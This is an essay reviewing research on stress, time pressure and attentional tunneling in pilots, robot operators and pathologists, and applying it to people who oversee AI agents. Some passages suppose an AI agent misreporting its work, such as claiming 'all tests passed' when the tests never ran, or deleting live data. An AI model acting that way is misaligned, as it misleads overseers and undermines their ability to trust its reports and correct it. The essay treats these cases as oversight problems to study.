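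The best evidence comes from animals. In the experiments that Arnsten reviews, quite mild stress made rats and monkeys worse at remembering locations. The animals often repeated the same response, which is consistent with a failing prefrontal cortex. Stressed rats did badly on a maze task that depends on the prefrontal cortex but performed normally on a task in the same maze that doesn't. Drugs that block the relevant receptors prevented the impairment, which is good evidence of cause. In people, a beta-blocker, which blocks one of noradrenaline's receptors, prevented stress from reducing cognitive flexibility. The animal results are not uniform, however. *Sex differences in cognitive flexibility are driven by the estrous cycle* reports that acute stress made rats slower to learn a new rule, but an earlier study of male rats, which used a different procedure, had not found this.

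Dehais and colleagues extend the argument to people at work. They place healthy and brain-injured people on one "cognitive continuum", along which overload, fatigue or stress can move a healthy operator towards the condition of a patient with damage to the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex). On this view, a captain who keeps circling has a temporary form of the same impairment as a patient who keeps sorting by colour.

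Recent experiments have cast doubt on the claim that stress makes people fall back on habit. The claim rests largely on two studies by Schwabe and Wolf, from 2009 and 2010. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both exactly. Volunteers learned which of two symbols on a screen usually brought a sip of chocolate milk and which of another two brought orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Someone acting on a goal should now choose the symbol for the flavour they had just eaten less often, while someone acting from habit should choose it as often as before. In the original studies, the stressed volunteers kept choosing it. In the replications, with 80 and 95 people, both the stressed and unstressed groups kept choosing it, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress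 to disrupt. One likely reason is that the meal had put people off both drinks.

So these replications neither confirm nor refute the original result, but they raise doubts about the method. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the meal doesn't make the reward unattractive enough, researchers can mistake a deliberate choice for a habit. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to create habits in people experimentally, although overtraining readily creates them in rats.

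Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, avoided the food problem. Their 129 volunteers first learned a rule for pressing one of two keys when a picture appeared. Half then went through a stressful procedure. Everyone next practised a fixed response to each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture, to win money or avoid losing it. Finally, they had to follow the original rule again, which sometimes called for the opposite key. The practised response interfered no more in the stressed group than in the other. With a sample this large, the study would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect, so the null result is some evidence against one. Newer work such as *Mechanistic insights into combined prefrontal tDCS and vagal nerve stimulation* still presents the shift to habit as an established fact.

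### Testing the prefrontal account

Much of the evidence linking human perseveration to the prefrontal cortex is correlational. Dehais and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study in which volunteers, with money at stake, decided whether to land in a simplified flying task. Those who made riskier and more perseverative decisions had less activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Low activity may have caused those decisions, but it may also have resulted from them, since people who had already settled on landing would have had less to think about. *Psychosocial stress reversibly disrupts prefrontal processing and attentional control (2009)* provides slightly stronger evidence, because the disruption it describes in people under long-lasting stress was reversible. That makes a fixed difference between individuals a less likely explanation, though long-lasting stress differs from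 a sudden emergency.

Brain stimulation can test cause more directly. Dehais and colleagues cite two studies in which a weak current over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex improved people's ability to switch rules. They note that each study had only about 30 participants and that people vary a lot in their response to the technique. Together with the beta-blocker result, these studies are some evidence that the mechanism exists in humans, but they are far from showing that it affected anyone in a cockpit or an operating theatre.

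There is doubt about the location, too. According to research that Shields and colleagues summarise, damage to the left *ventrolateral* prefrontal cortex, lower down, goes with poor flexibility, while the dorsolateral part matters more for working memory. Their own results also include one that fits badly with the idea of failing control. When a task required people to hold back a response they were primed to make, stress improved their performance, by 0.30. If stress had handed control to automatic responses, it should have become harder to hold one back. (The result comes from few experiments, with an interval that almost reaches zero.)

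They also found that volunteers who took cortisol, the best-known stress hormone, showed no loss of flexibility, even though a modest dose raises cortisol several times as much as a stressful experience does. This rules out cortisol alone as the cause, but it does not rule out Arnsten's explanation of the rapid impairment, which depends on noradrenaline and dopamine.

A bigger difficulty is that the account can accommodate almost any result. Dehais and colleagues attribute perseveration both to overload, such as juggling several tasks, and to underload, such as watching a quiet screen, because they hold that both reduce dorsolateral activity. Suppose a researcher stresses half of a group and compares the two halves. If the stressed half perseverates more, the explanation can be that stress pushed them past the top of the inverted U. If it perseverates less, the explanation can be that they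 were too relaxed before. If there is no difference, the two halves may be at the same height on opposite slopes. Dehais and colleagues also suggest that perseveration can come from *increased* prefrontal activity, because an interruption can raise that activity and focus people on finishing what they started.

The inverted U may still be right. Measurements of receptors and single neurons support Arnsten's version, unlike the old rule of thumb that moderate arousal is best. Staal traces that rule to a 1908 experiment in which Yerkes and Dodson used electric shocks of doubtful calibration to teach mice to choose between a white and a black passage. The problem is applying the curve to human operators when nobody has measured where on it they are. A fair test would measure arousal independently at three or more levels, specify beforehand where performance should peak, and check whether perseverative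 errors are lowest there and rise on both sides.

Research on exercise suggests that arousal can affect cognition in different ways. *Effects of acute exercise on cognitive function (2025)*, which combines 30 systematic reviews, found that a single bout of exercise improves cognition by about a third of a standard deviation. Oberste, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Acute Exercise-Induced Set Shifting Benefits in Healthy Adults and Its Moderators*, report that exercise helps people switch between rules. Dehais and colleagues, however, cite physically demanding conditions as a cause of perseverative errors. Both claims could be true if the harm occurs during hard exertion and the benefit follows it, but a racing heart alone does not show that someone is about to lock on.

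The account's prediction about control is easier to test. Arnsten reports that people who believed they could control a stressor, even wrongly, often performed normally, and *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress* describes the same difference in animals. Laboratory studies may therefore understate the harm from stress, because ethical rules require that volunteers be free to leave, which gives them some control. This limits human experiments, but it also lets supporters of the theory explain away null results.

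### Time pressure and the wish for closure

Whether a deadline counts as stress depends on the definition. Staal notes that some researchers list time pressure as a stressor alongside heat and noise. He prefers McGrath's definition, in which stress depends on how great people think the demand is, how well they think they can cope with it, and how much coping matters to them. By that definition, a reviewer with ten minutes for a five-minute job is not under stress, nor is one who doesn't care about the result. Shields and colleagues accepted only experiments with an established stressor, a threat of being judged, or biological signs of stress, so their estimate of −0.30 cannot be taken as the effect of a deadline.

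Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, explain the effects of time pressure by a "need for closure" rather than by stress chemistry. This need is a desire for definite knowledge on some question, and it varies between people and between situations. It leads people to "seize" on an answer quickly and then "freeze" on it, because reopening the question would bring back the uncertainty they wanted to escape.

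Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested the freezing part in three experiments with 200 high-school pupils and 144 trainee teachers. They measured three biases: giving too much weight to the first information about a person, judging by ethnic stereotype, and anchoring on an initial number. They predicted that all three would increase when people had to hurry and decrease when people feared that others would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong. The results supported both predictions. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reported the same pattern for first impressions in three more experiments. In two of these, the researchers varied the consequences of a mistake for the person being judged instead of the judge's risk of embarrassment.

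People relied less on first impressions when they expected to answer for them. Running out of time to read the later information would not explain this, though it could make first impressions dominate without any wish for closure. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* reports a similar result for fatigue. Students who had just sat a long final examination relied more on early information about a person than fresh students did, and the difference disappeared when they had to account for their impressions. Accountability should not have helped if the tired students lacked the capacity to think further, although it may have made them put in extra effort to compensate. The paper also discusses lost capacity as a rival explanation. Researchers working within Kruglanski's theory ran all of these experiments, and the judgments were mostly about other people's character, which is quite different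 from deciding whether code works. Tetlock called the wider evidence on accountability "inconsistent and confusing", at least on the surface.

Kruglanski and Freund define freezing as becoming less aware of plausible alternatives and of inconsistent evidence. Anyone short of time has to decide on less evidence, but a person who stops early for good reasons knows what they haven't checked. An experimenter could distinguish freezing from sensibly stopping early by asking hurried reviewers afterwards what else might explain the trace and how sure they are.

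### Locking on without pressure

In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each student that they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers, and later revealed that this feedback was invented. Students who had heard that they did well still rated their ability at the task higher than those who had heard that they did badly. Observers who had watched both the feedback and the correction misjudged the students' ability in the same way. Students largely stopped misjudging their own ability only when the experimenters also explained how such beliefs can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited.

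Everyone in this experiment noticed the correction. The usual explanation is that people had already found reasons for the score, such as a talent for reading emotions, and kept believing those reasons after the score was discredited. The same could happen to an overseer who learns that an agent's "all tests passed" message was wrong because the tests never ran. By then the overseer may have decided, partly because of that message, that the design is sensible and the code tidy, and may go on trusting the work.

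*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reviews experiments the researchers had published in 2008 on how chess players get stuck on a first idea. "Einstellung" is the German term for the way a familiar solution blocks the discovery of a better one. The researchers showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous one in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked them to find the shortest. All the players quickly spotted the famous one and said they were looking for something shorter. In another version, the researchers moved one black bishop so that only the three-move mate worked.

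| Players, by strength above the average | Found the short mate with the famous one available | Found it with the famous one blocked |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5 standard deviations) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

With the famous mate on the board, the experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. Bilalić and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Those given the two-solution position said they were searching for a shorter mate, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the famous one, and none found the shorter one. The researchers concluded that a player's first idea directs attention to whatever fits it without the player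 knowing, so those who reported an open search were probably sincere.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a similar pattern with 17 experts and 17 novices, but the familiar move lost its hold when players could see that it failed. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it, and their gaze stayed on that part of the board. The experts who found the best move gradually looked away from that area. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert and only a minority of the novices played it, and players in both groups gradually shifted their gaze elsewhere.

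The chess results do not show perseveration in the strict sense, because the famous mate does win the game, so players who stayed with it were not defying any evidence. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism lies behind many other biases, but they present this as a proposal for future work. The experiments do establish that attention can stay on one idea while a person sincerely reports looking for others, that skill reduces this effect without eliminating it, and that it can happen without a stressor.

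### Reading a trace instead of flying

A pilot's instruments change while the aircraft keeps moving, and a warning may sound for only a few seconds. An agent's trace stays on the screen, so the overseer can reread and search it, and can usually pause the agent first. Most of the evidence an overseer neglects will be something they scrolled past or never opened, and they could still recover it. None of the volunteers in these experiments read an agent's trace, so applying the explanations to overseers takes some inference.

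If Easterbrook was right, a stressed overseer should read the part of the trace that worries them at least as well as usual but miss what is elsewhere, such as the other agent's window, the list of changed files or the running cost. Showing everything in a single column of text would then reduce the harm. If Shields and colleagues are right that stressed people react to whatever is striking, a single column won't help much, because a harmless warning in red will draw attention away from a disastrous command in ordinary type.

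The prefrontal account implies that overload does not impair most trace review, because the overseer is sitting down, in no danger, and has a stop button, and a sense of control seems to protect people. The risk should rise sharply when the button doesn't work and the agent is deleting live data. The account predicts that the overseer will then forget earlier steps and repeat a fix that has already failed. A long trace should make this worse, since Shields and colleagues found that stress harmed working memory mainly when people had a lot to hold in mind. Dehais and colleagues' claim about underload suggests a separate danger in long, uneventful runs, where the overseer keeps approving requests after they have stopped being routine. The results would support the theory only if errors were lowest somewhere between these extremes.

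According to Kruglanski's theory, an ordinary deadline can make reviewers lock onto a judgment, even without acute stress. The theory predicts that a hurried reviewer will accept the first adequate interpretation of the run, often the agent's own closing summary, and then struggle to name another. Researchers could easily test this by showing reviewers the same summary and list of code changes in either order, with and without a deadline. If the theory holds, the order should affect the verdict more when time is short.

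The chess and suicide-note experiments suggest that overseers can lock onto a failing judgment even without stress or a deadline. An experienced engineer with plenty of time may blame a failing run on a network fault and report having considered everything else, despite having opened only the network logs. Engineers are most likely to stick with an explanation that accounts for nearly all of the errors, because they would soon drop one that plainly failed. A log viewer can record which files reviewers open and what they search for. Researchers could then compare this record with what reviewers say they checked, much as Bilalić and colleagues did with eye movements.

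## Experiments with pilots and robot operators

Pilots and robot operators have to keep up with a moving machine, so researchers who study them change something in the middle of a task and record who notices. Most of these experiments use flight simulators or simplified cockpit displays. One uses a real robot that starts acting on its own while its operator is busy with something else, so it is the closest of them to a conflict with an AI agent.

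### A robot that turned for home

In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) asked 23 French defence staff to operate a ground robot from a closed room. The robot could navigate by itself, but moving the joystick overrode the automatic mode until the operator let go. A large panoramic video filled the upper part of the screen, with a map and several status panels below it. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side. The operator then took over and tried to drive close enough to read both messages.

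At that point an experimenter triggered a low-battery failure, and the robot switched to automatic mode and set off for its base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery" under it, the mode label "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission label changed from "Search target" to "Back to base". The operators had practised this failure once in training, along with three others, and knew they should let the robot return to base immediately.

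Twelve randomly chosen operators received only those alerts. The other 11 also received what the researchers call a cognitive countermeasure, an interface change that briefly removes the information a person is absorbed in and shows what they are missing. The video disappeared for one second, then an explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation overlaid for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

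Without the help, eight of the 12 kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but all eight said afterwards they had not noticed any of the three alerts. The other four spotted the failure quickly and let the robot leave. With the help, all 11 understood what had happened, and ten let the robot go home. The remaining operator knowingly carried on for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended, believing the battery would last.

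A companion paper, *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012), describes 13 operators who faced the same failure without help, and separates those who persisted from those who did not. Both papers report where people looked, using eight marked regions of the screen (areas of interest) and a ninth category for everything else. The table's figures cover the period after the failure.

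| | 2011, no help (12 people) | 2011, helped (11) | 2012, persisted (9) | 2012, noticed unaided (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number who persisted | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% | 95% | 82% |
| Areas looked at, out of 9 | 4.66 | 7.81 | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | +11.5 | +1.6 | +16.8 | +3.2 |

The 2012 paper should not count as an independent replication. Its averages across all 13 people, 91% of the time on the video and 4.5 areas, are almost the same as those for the 2011 group that had no help. Everyone in the 2012 sample and some of the 2011 sample came from the same institute, so some operators may well have taken part in both.

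It does provide a check on operators' own accounts. Someone who saw a warning and ignored it might later say they never noticed it. But none of the nine who persisted looked at the battery icon after the failure, while all four of the others did. The nine looked at about three areas each, so a few may have glanced at one of the other two alerts.

This is mostly attentional tunneling, since the operators did not take in the alerts. They did notice one piece of contrary evidence, which was that the robot rolled away whenever they released the joystick. Most responded by repeatedly taking control again, which looks more like perseveration. They could tell that something was wrong but kept trying to read the target, and did not connect the robot's behaviour with a failure they had rehearsed within the previous hour or so.

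### Which part of the help worked?

Luck is a poor explanation of the main result, even with groups this small. Nine people persisted in the 2011 experiment. If the help had made no difference, random assignment would have split those nine between the groups this unevenly less than 1% of the time. The researchers dropped a twelfth person from the helped group because the eye tracker malfunctioned. If that person persisted too, the chance rises to about 4%.

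The size of the effect is much less certain. Eight of 12 people persisting is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 90%, and one of 11 is compatible with any rate up to about 41%. Each person experienced the failure only once. An operator who has seen the video vanish several times, sometimes for no good reason, might respond differently.

Removing the video, explaining the failure and stopping the robot happened together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Eye recordings show that nine of the 11 looked away from the video area within a second of its going blank, before the explanation appeared, and eight of those nine looked first at the battery gauge or the mission panel. Removing the video was apparently enough to make them look somewhere useful, but it is unknown whether they would have understood the failure without the explanation. Stopping the robot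 may also have helped, since it ended the struggle over the joystick and gave people time to read.

A plain message in the middle of the video might have worked as well as removing the video. Dehais and colleagues argue that adding alarms does not help someone who neglects alarms, and that the interface should first detach the person's attention from what they are doing. But the alerts in their comparison group were small, silent changes outside the video. To show that removing the video works better than a good alarm, they would have needed a third group that got the same large explanation with the video still running.

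The timing limits the result further. The help arrived at the same moment as the failure, before anyone could persist. It prevented people from missing a change, which is different from freeing someone who has been stuck for several minutes. Judging by the unhelped group, about a third of the people who got help would have noticed the failure anyway. The experimenters also knew exactly when to intervene because they had caused the failure. Dehais and colleagues call the method a last option for dangerous situations where ordinary alerts have failed, because taking information away can itself be unsafe. They had tried it earlier in a flight simulator, where two of 13 pilots also knowingly pressed on.

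The gaze and heart-rate figures look like strong extra support, but they largely repeat the main result. An operator who has let the robot go has nothing left to read on the video and no joystick to fight with, so they can look around and calm down. The four people in 2012 who noticed the failure unaided had almost the same number of areas and nearly the same heart rate as the helped group. These measures probably separate people who had stopped driving from people who were still at it, whatever made them stop. (Researchers have since used recordings from this robot to train software that detects tunneling.)

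### Alarms that nobody reports

All the robot's alerts were visual. Designers often prefer sounds for urgent warnings because people can hear them while looking elsewhere. However, the investigators of Flight 447 could not establish whether its crew had heard the stall warning. People in aviation have usually attributed such cases to pilots choosing to ignore the alarm, having trouble hearing it or taking a conscious risk. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), a study of 28 general aviation pilots in a simulator, presents evidence for inattentional deafness as another cause.

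In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) measured how often people fail to notice sounds during a task like air traffic control. Twenty students guided one or two aircraft along a corridor on a screen, working out each new heading in their heads, and clicked on other aircraft when a visual alert flashed beside them. Meanwhile, a tone played about every four seconds. The students could ignore the low tones, but one in five was an octave higher, and they had to press a button when they heard one of these.

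The students missed 2% of the high tones when they only listened, 29% while guiding one aircraft, and 46% while guiding two. They did not press the button for the wrong tone any more often with two aircraft, so they weren't simply confusing the two sounds. The number of stationary aircraft around the corridor made no difference. In an earlier version of the task, where the computer worked out the headings, people missed only about 6% even under the heavier load. Causse and colleagues think the mental arithmetic caused most of the misses.

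Some of those misses may have been reasonable choices. The score on the screen fell when a student steered badly or missed a visual alert, but not when they missed a tone, although the experimenters had stressed that the tones mattered. A student steering two aircraft therefore had good reason to put off pressing the button. The second aircraft also always arrived halfway through a run, so students had been at the task for longer when the load was heavier. The tones had nothing to do with the aircraft, so reporting them was quite different from a controller hearing a collision warning.

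Brain recordings help show whether people in such experiments ignore a sound or fail to register it. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) had students judge from a cockpit display whether a landing was possible while listening for an unusual tone. In the harder trials, the students left more than 31% of these tones unreported. The brain's early response to sound, about a tenth of a second after the tone, was as strong as in easy trials, but a later response, which normally appears when someone detects a sound they are listening for, was much weaker.

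So the sound reached the hearing system, but in hard trials people gave it less attention afterwards. This counts against the idea that they heard every tone clearly and chose not to report some of them. The students had to answer the landing question before they could report the tone, so they might have forgotten it, but this result makes forgetting less likely to be the whole explanation. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* reports that pilots also missed alarms while flying a real aircraft.

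These experiments show that a busy person can fail to take in a warning they are able to hear, but none tests whether someone holds on to a mistaken judgment. Better sounds may reduce missed warnings. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested harsh, rough-sounding alarms for this purpose, which is another reason to compare the robot's vanishing video with a well-designed alarm before preferring the video.

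### Paying people to land

People also persist when they know the risk. Pilots who break off a landing burn more fuel, arrive late and have to fit back into the traffic. *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making* (Causse, Dehais and colleagues, 2013) mentions an airline that paid passengers a dollar for every minute of delay, until one of its crews tried to land through a thunderstorm and crashed.

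Researchers recreated this pressure with money. Volunteers who were not pilots looked at a simplified landing instrument and had two and a half seconds to decide whether to land or go around. The approach was safe if two markers were near the middle of their scales and unsafe if both were far out. In the ambiguous cases between these, landing succeeded half the time. In some runs the volunteers learned only whether they had been right, while in others they also won or lost money.

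| Decision | Approach was safe | Approach was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Land | +€5 | −€2 |
| Go around | −€5 | −€2 |

When money was at stake, 12 volunteers decided faster and accepted 70% of the ambiguous landings, compared with 31% when it was not. Among six more volunteers who did the task in a brain scanner, the acceptance rate rose from 46% to 66% with money at stake. The researchers interpret this as emotion temporarily impairing rational decision-making.

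The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. If *p* is the chance that the approach is safe, landing is worth 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) euros on average and going around is worth −5*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Landing is therefore better by 10*p* euros, so going around saved no money even when a crash was certain. In an ambiguous case, landing earns €1.50 on average, while going around loses €3.50. Anyone interested only in the money should have landed every time. The volunteers still refused 30% of the ambiguous landings, presumably because the experimenters had told them that safety mattered and showed them a safety score after each run.

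Causse and colleagues chose these payoffs because a go-around always has some downside for a real pilot, while a crash is very unlikely. That is a fair description of the pressure, but a person who responds to it may be reasoning well. Every decision also starts with a new picture, so participants have no earlier judgment to persist in. The task therefore provides evidence about risk-taking. *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots* reports that the 19 pilots in one version of the experiment also made riskier decisions under the incentive.

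The claim that people who decide badly in this task have a less active right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex comes from *Affective decision making under uncertainty during a plausible aviation task* (Causse, Péran and colleagues, 2013), a larger scanning study of 15 non-pilots. The researchers scored each person on how well they told good approaches from bad ones in the ambiguous cases with money at stake. The score is hard to interpret because ambiguous landings succeeded or failed at random, so volunteers could not have learned to do better.

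For overseers, the payoff table is more useful than the brain scans. If a team counts the tasks its agents finish and a reviewer has to justify every run they stop, each pause counts against the reviewer, even when it is justified, while the harm from a bad run may fall on someone else months later. A screen that redirects the reviewer's attention will not change these incentives, but making it easier to pause an agent might.

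### Who carries on into bad weather

The correlation between pilots' card-sorting errors and their decisions to continue a landing in bad weather seems closer to perseveration, since card sorting is a clinical test for it and pilots who continued were sticking to a plan they should have dropped. But Dehais and colleagues, who cite the correlation in their review, specify that it was with total errors, including perseverative ones. People also make errors on this test because they are slow to work out the rule or lose track of it halfway through. A pilot with a high total may be poor at several kinds of thinking, any of which could lead to a bad landing decision.

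*Cognitive aging and flight performances in general aviation pilots* (2011), the source of the correlation, was designed to test whether private pilots, who have no upper age limit, fly worse as they get older. It concluded that cognitive tests predict flying performance better than age does, and that flight experience also helps. The study is reasonable evidence that mental ability matters for flying in general, but weak evidence that a person who clings to a sorting rule will cling to a flight plan. It is even weaker evidence that the same test would identify people who are bad at supervising software.

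In the 2012 paper, the four robot operators who later noticed the battery failure had looked at more of the screen than the others from the start of the mission. With only four of them, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that a habit of looking around may protect people better than a late effort to do so.

### Aiming a helmet display

In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (2024), Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues tested 18 military pilots who averaged about 3,000 flying hours. The simulator showed only grey cloud outside, and the pilots had to keep the wings level using a projected horizon line. At the same time, they turned their heads to keep a moving cross inside a circle that followed their head movements, as they would when aiming with a helmet display. The circle was either 30 degrees wide, which made the tracking very easy, or 1.5 degrees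 wide, which is typical for aiming a weapon. In some runs there was no circle and the pilots only had to fly.

A minute into each run, the aircraft began a slow roll to one side, too gentle for a pilot in a real aircraft to feel. The roll reached an average of 11.4 degrees with no circle and 17.9 degrees with the narrow circle before pilots brought the aircraft back. Pilots sometimes also pushed the stick the wrong way and made the roll worse. Six of the 18 did this at least once with no circle, 11 with the wide one and 14 with the narrow one. More pilots made this mistake with the wide circle than with no circle, even though they kept the cross inside it almost all the time.

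Calling this tunneling goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers told the pilots to treat both tasks as equally important, and people who divide their attention between two tasks usually do each less well. To show tunneling in Wickens's sense, the researchers would have needed evidence that pilots gave the circle more attention than it deserved, but they did not record eye movements. They also suggest another cause for the wrong-way corrections, which is that pilots had to move their heads with the target but the stick against the roll, and this is confusing. The pilots also knew that they were losing track of the roll. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated their awareness of it at about 97 with no circle and 64 with the narrow one. The robot operators who persisted were unaware of what they were missing.

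In half the runs, the researchers scattered more than 50 extra symbols over the display, many of them similar to the target. The pilots disliked the clutter, but it had no measurable effect on either task. In the air traffic experiment, people missed more alarms when they had more to work out, but extra aircraft on the screen made no difference. Each study had only about 20 people, so a small effect is still possible. Even so, reducing an overseer's mental work may help more than tidying their screen. Clutter could be worse in a trace than in a cockpit, though, because a pilot can dismiss an irrelevant symbol at a glance, while a reviewer has to read a paragraph to find out that it is irrelevant.

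### From instruments to text

The robot operators had less than a minute to notice the failure, and the students listening for alarms had about four seconds before the next tone. A person reviewing a finished run may have an hour, so the percentages of missed alarms can't be applied to agent review. A fair equivalent would be the share of important lines that reviewers have missed when they approve the work. Someone supervising live runs is closer to the robot operator's position, especially with several agents, because the others keep working while the overseer reads one agent's trace.

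Text also needs more interpretation than an instrument. The robot operators had learned what an orange battery meant, so looking at it gave them most of what they needed. Grigorev read the message announcing the destroy command, and it still looked logical to him. An eye tracker would have recorded him looking at the right sentence. The number of screen areas a person looks at clearly separated the robot operators, but it would be a poor way to assess a reviewer who scrolls through every file without working out what has changed.

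The robot was also right. Its software had detected a real fault, its designers had decided in advance what the operator should do, and the help persuaded people to stop overriding it. An overseer often has the opposite problem and needs to stop trusting an agent that is going wrong. If the agent writes the explanation that takes over the screen, its mistakes will appear where the overseer is most likely to believe them, so the explanation has to come from something that checks the agent independently.

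A silent defect sets off no alarm and offers no obvious moment to interrupt the overseer. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants never produced evidence of the defect. Blanking part of the screen would not have helped them, because the interface had no evidence of it to show them.

The robot result applies more directly where a reliable check exists, such as a rule that detects any command about to delete live data. An overseer absorbed in a failing test could easily miss a coloured label beside the trace, as most of the operators who got no help missed three labels. Holding the command until the overseer answers a question about it would be harder to miss. It would also keep the agent paused while the overseer reads, as the robot was when its operators got their explanation.

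## Experiments on judging AI advice under time pressure

An overseer who stops to read an agent's account of its work still has to decide how much to believe it. Researchers study a simple version of this decision, in which a person answers a question alone, sees an AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The difference between the person's first and final answers indicates how much the advice influenced them.

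### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

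The best weight to put on advice depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of both average squared errors. If they are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so a high weight doesn't prove blind trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is too little if the adviser is as accurate as they are.

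The measure breaks down when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some researchers clip these values to the nearest limit, which hides the strongest reactions. Others, including Rosbach and colleagues, use a normalised version that divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. This version always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it.

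| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 58 | 60 | 66 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | undefined | 0.5 |

In the second row, the person moved away from the advice, but the normalised version gives them the same score as someone who moved a quarter of the way towards it. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it has the same mean, 0.5, as a group in which everyone moves halfway towards it.

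### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a real image-recognition model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

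Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some experts also made new mistakes by following the AI. The researchers counted these using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

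The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include every case where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The threshold also makes the count rather crude, since a change from 26% to 24% can count as an overturned judgment but one from 90% to 50% can't.

There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak because errors varied so much within each set of 19 that the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

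The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Its coefficients are roughly like weights on those two estimates.

| Assisted estimates | Coefficient for own first estimate | Coefficient for AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
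| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The experts gave the AI's advice nearly as much weight as their own judgment (a normalised weight of 0.48), and slightly more when a countdown put them under time pressure (0.54). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

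The experiment had no second round without the AI, so some of this apparent movement may have had nothing to do with it. Suppose the true figure is 40%, and an expert says 60% the first time and 45% on a fresh look two weeks later. If the AI's estimate is 42%, the expert's weight of advice is 0.83, even if they never looked at the AI's estimate. When a first estimate is far off by chance, the second is usually better, and a good AI's estimate will be close to that second one. This could explain part of the difference between good and bad advice in the table, and also part of the countdown's effect, because hurried first estimates were less accurate and so predicted the later ones less well.

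Rosbach and colleagues add that the experts seemed reluctant to accept advice, right or wrong, that contradicted their first view. They gave the AI almost half the weight on average, but often refused to let it change a conclusion. In 560 estimates, they followed it to the other side of the threshold only 67 times.

### When the AI shares the expert's mistake

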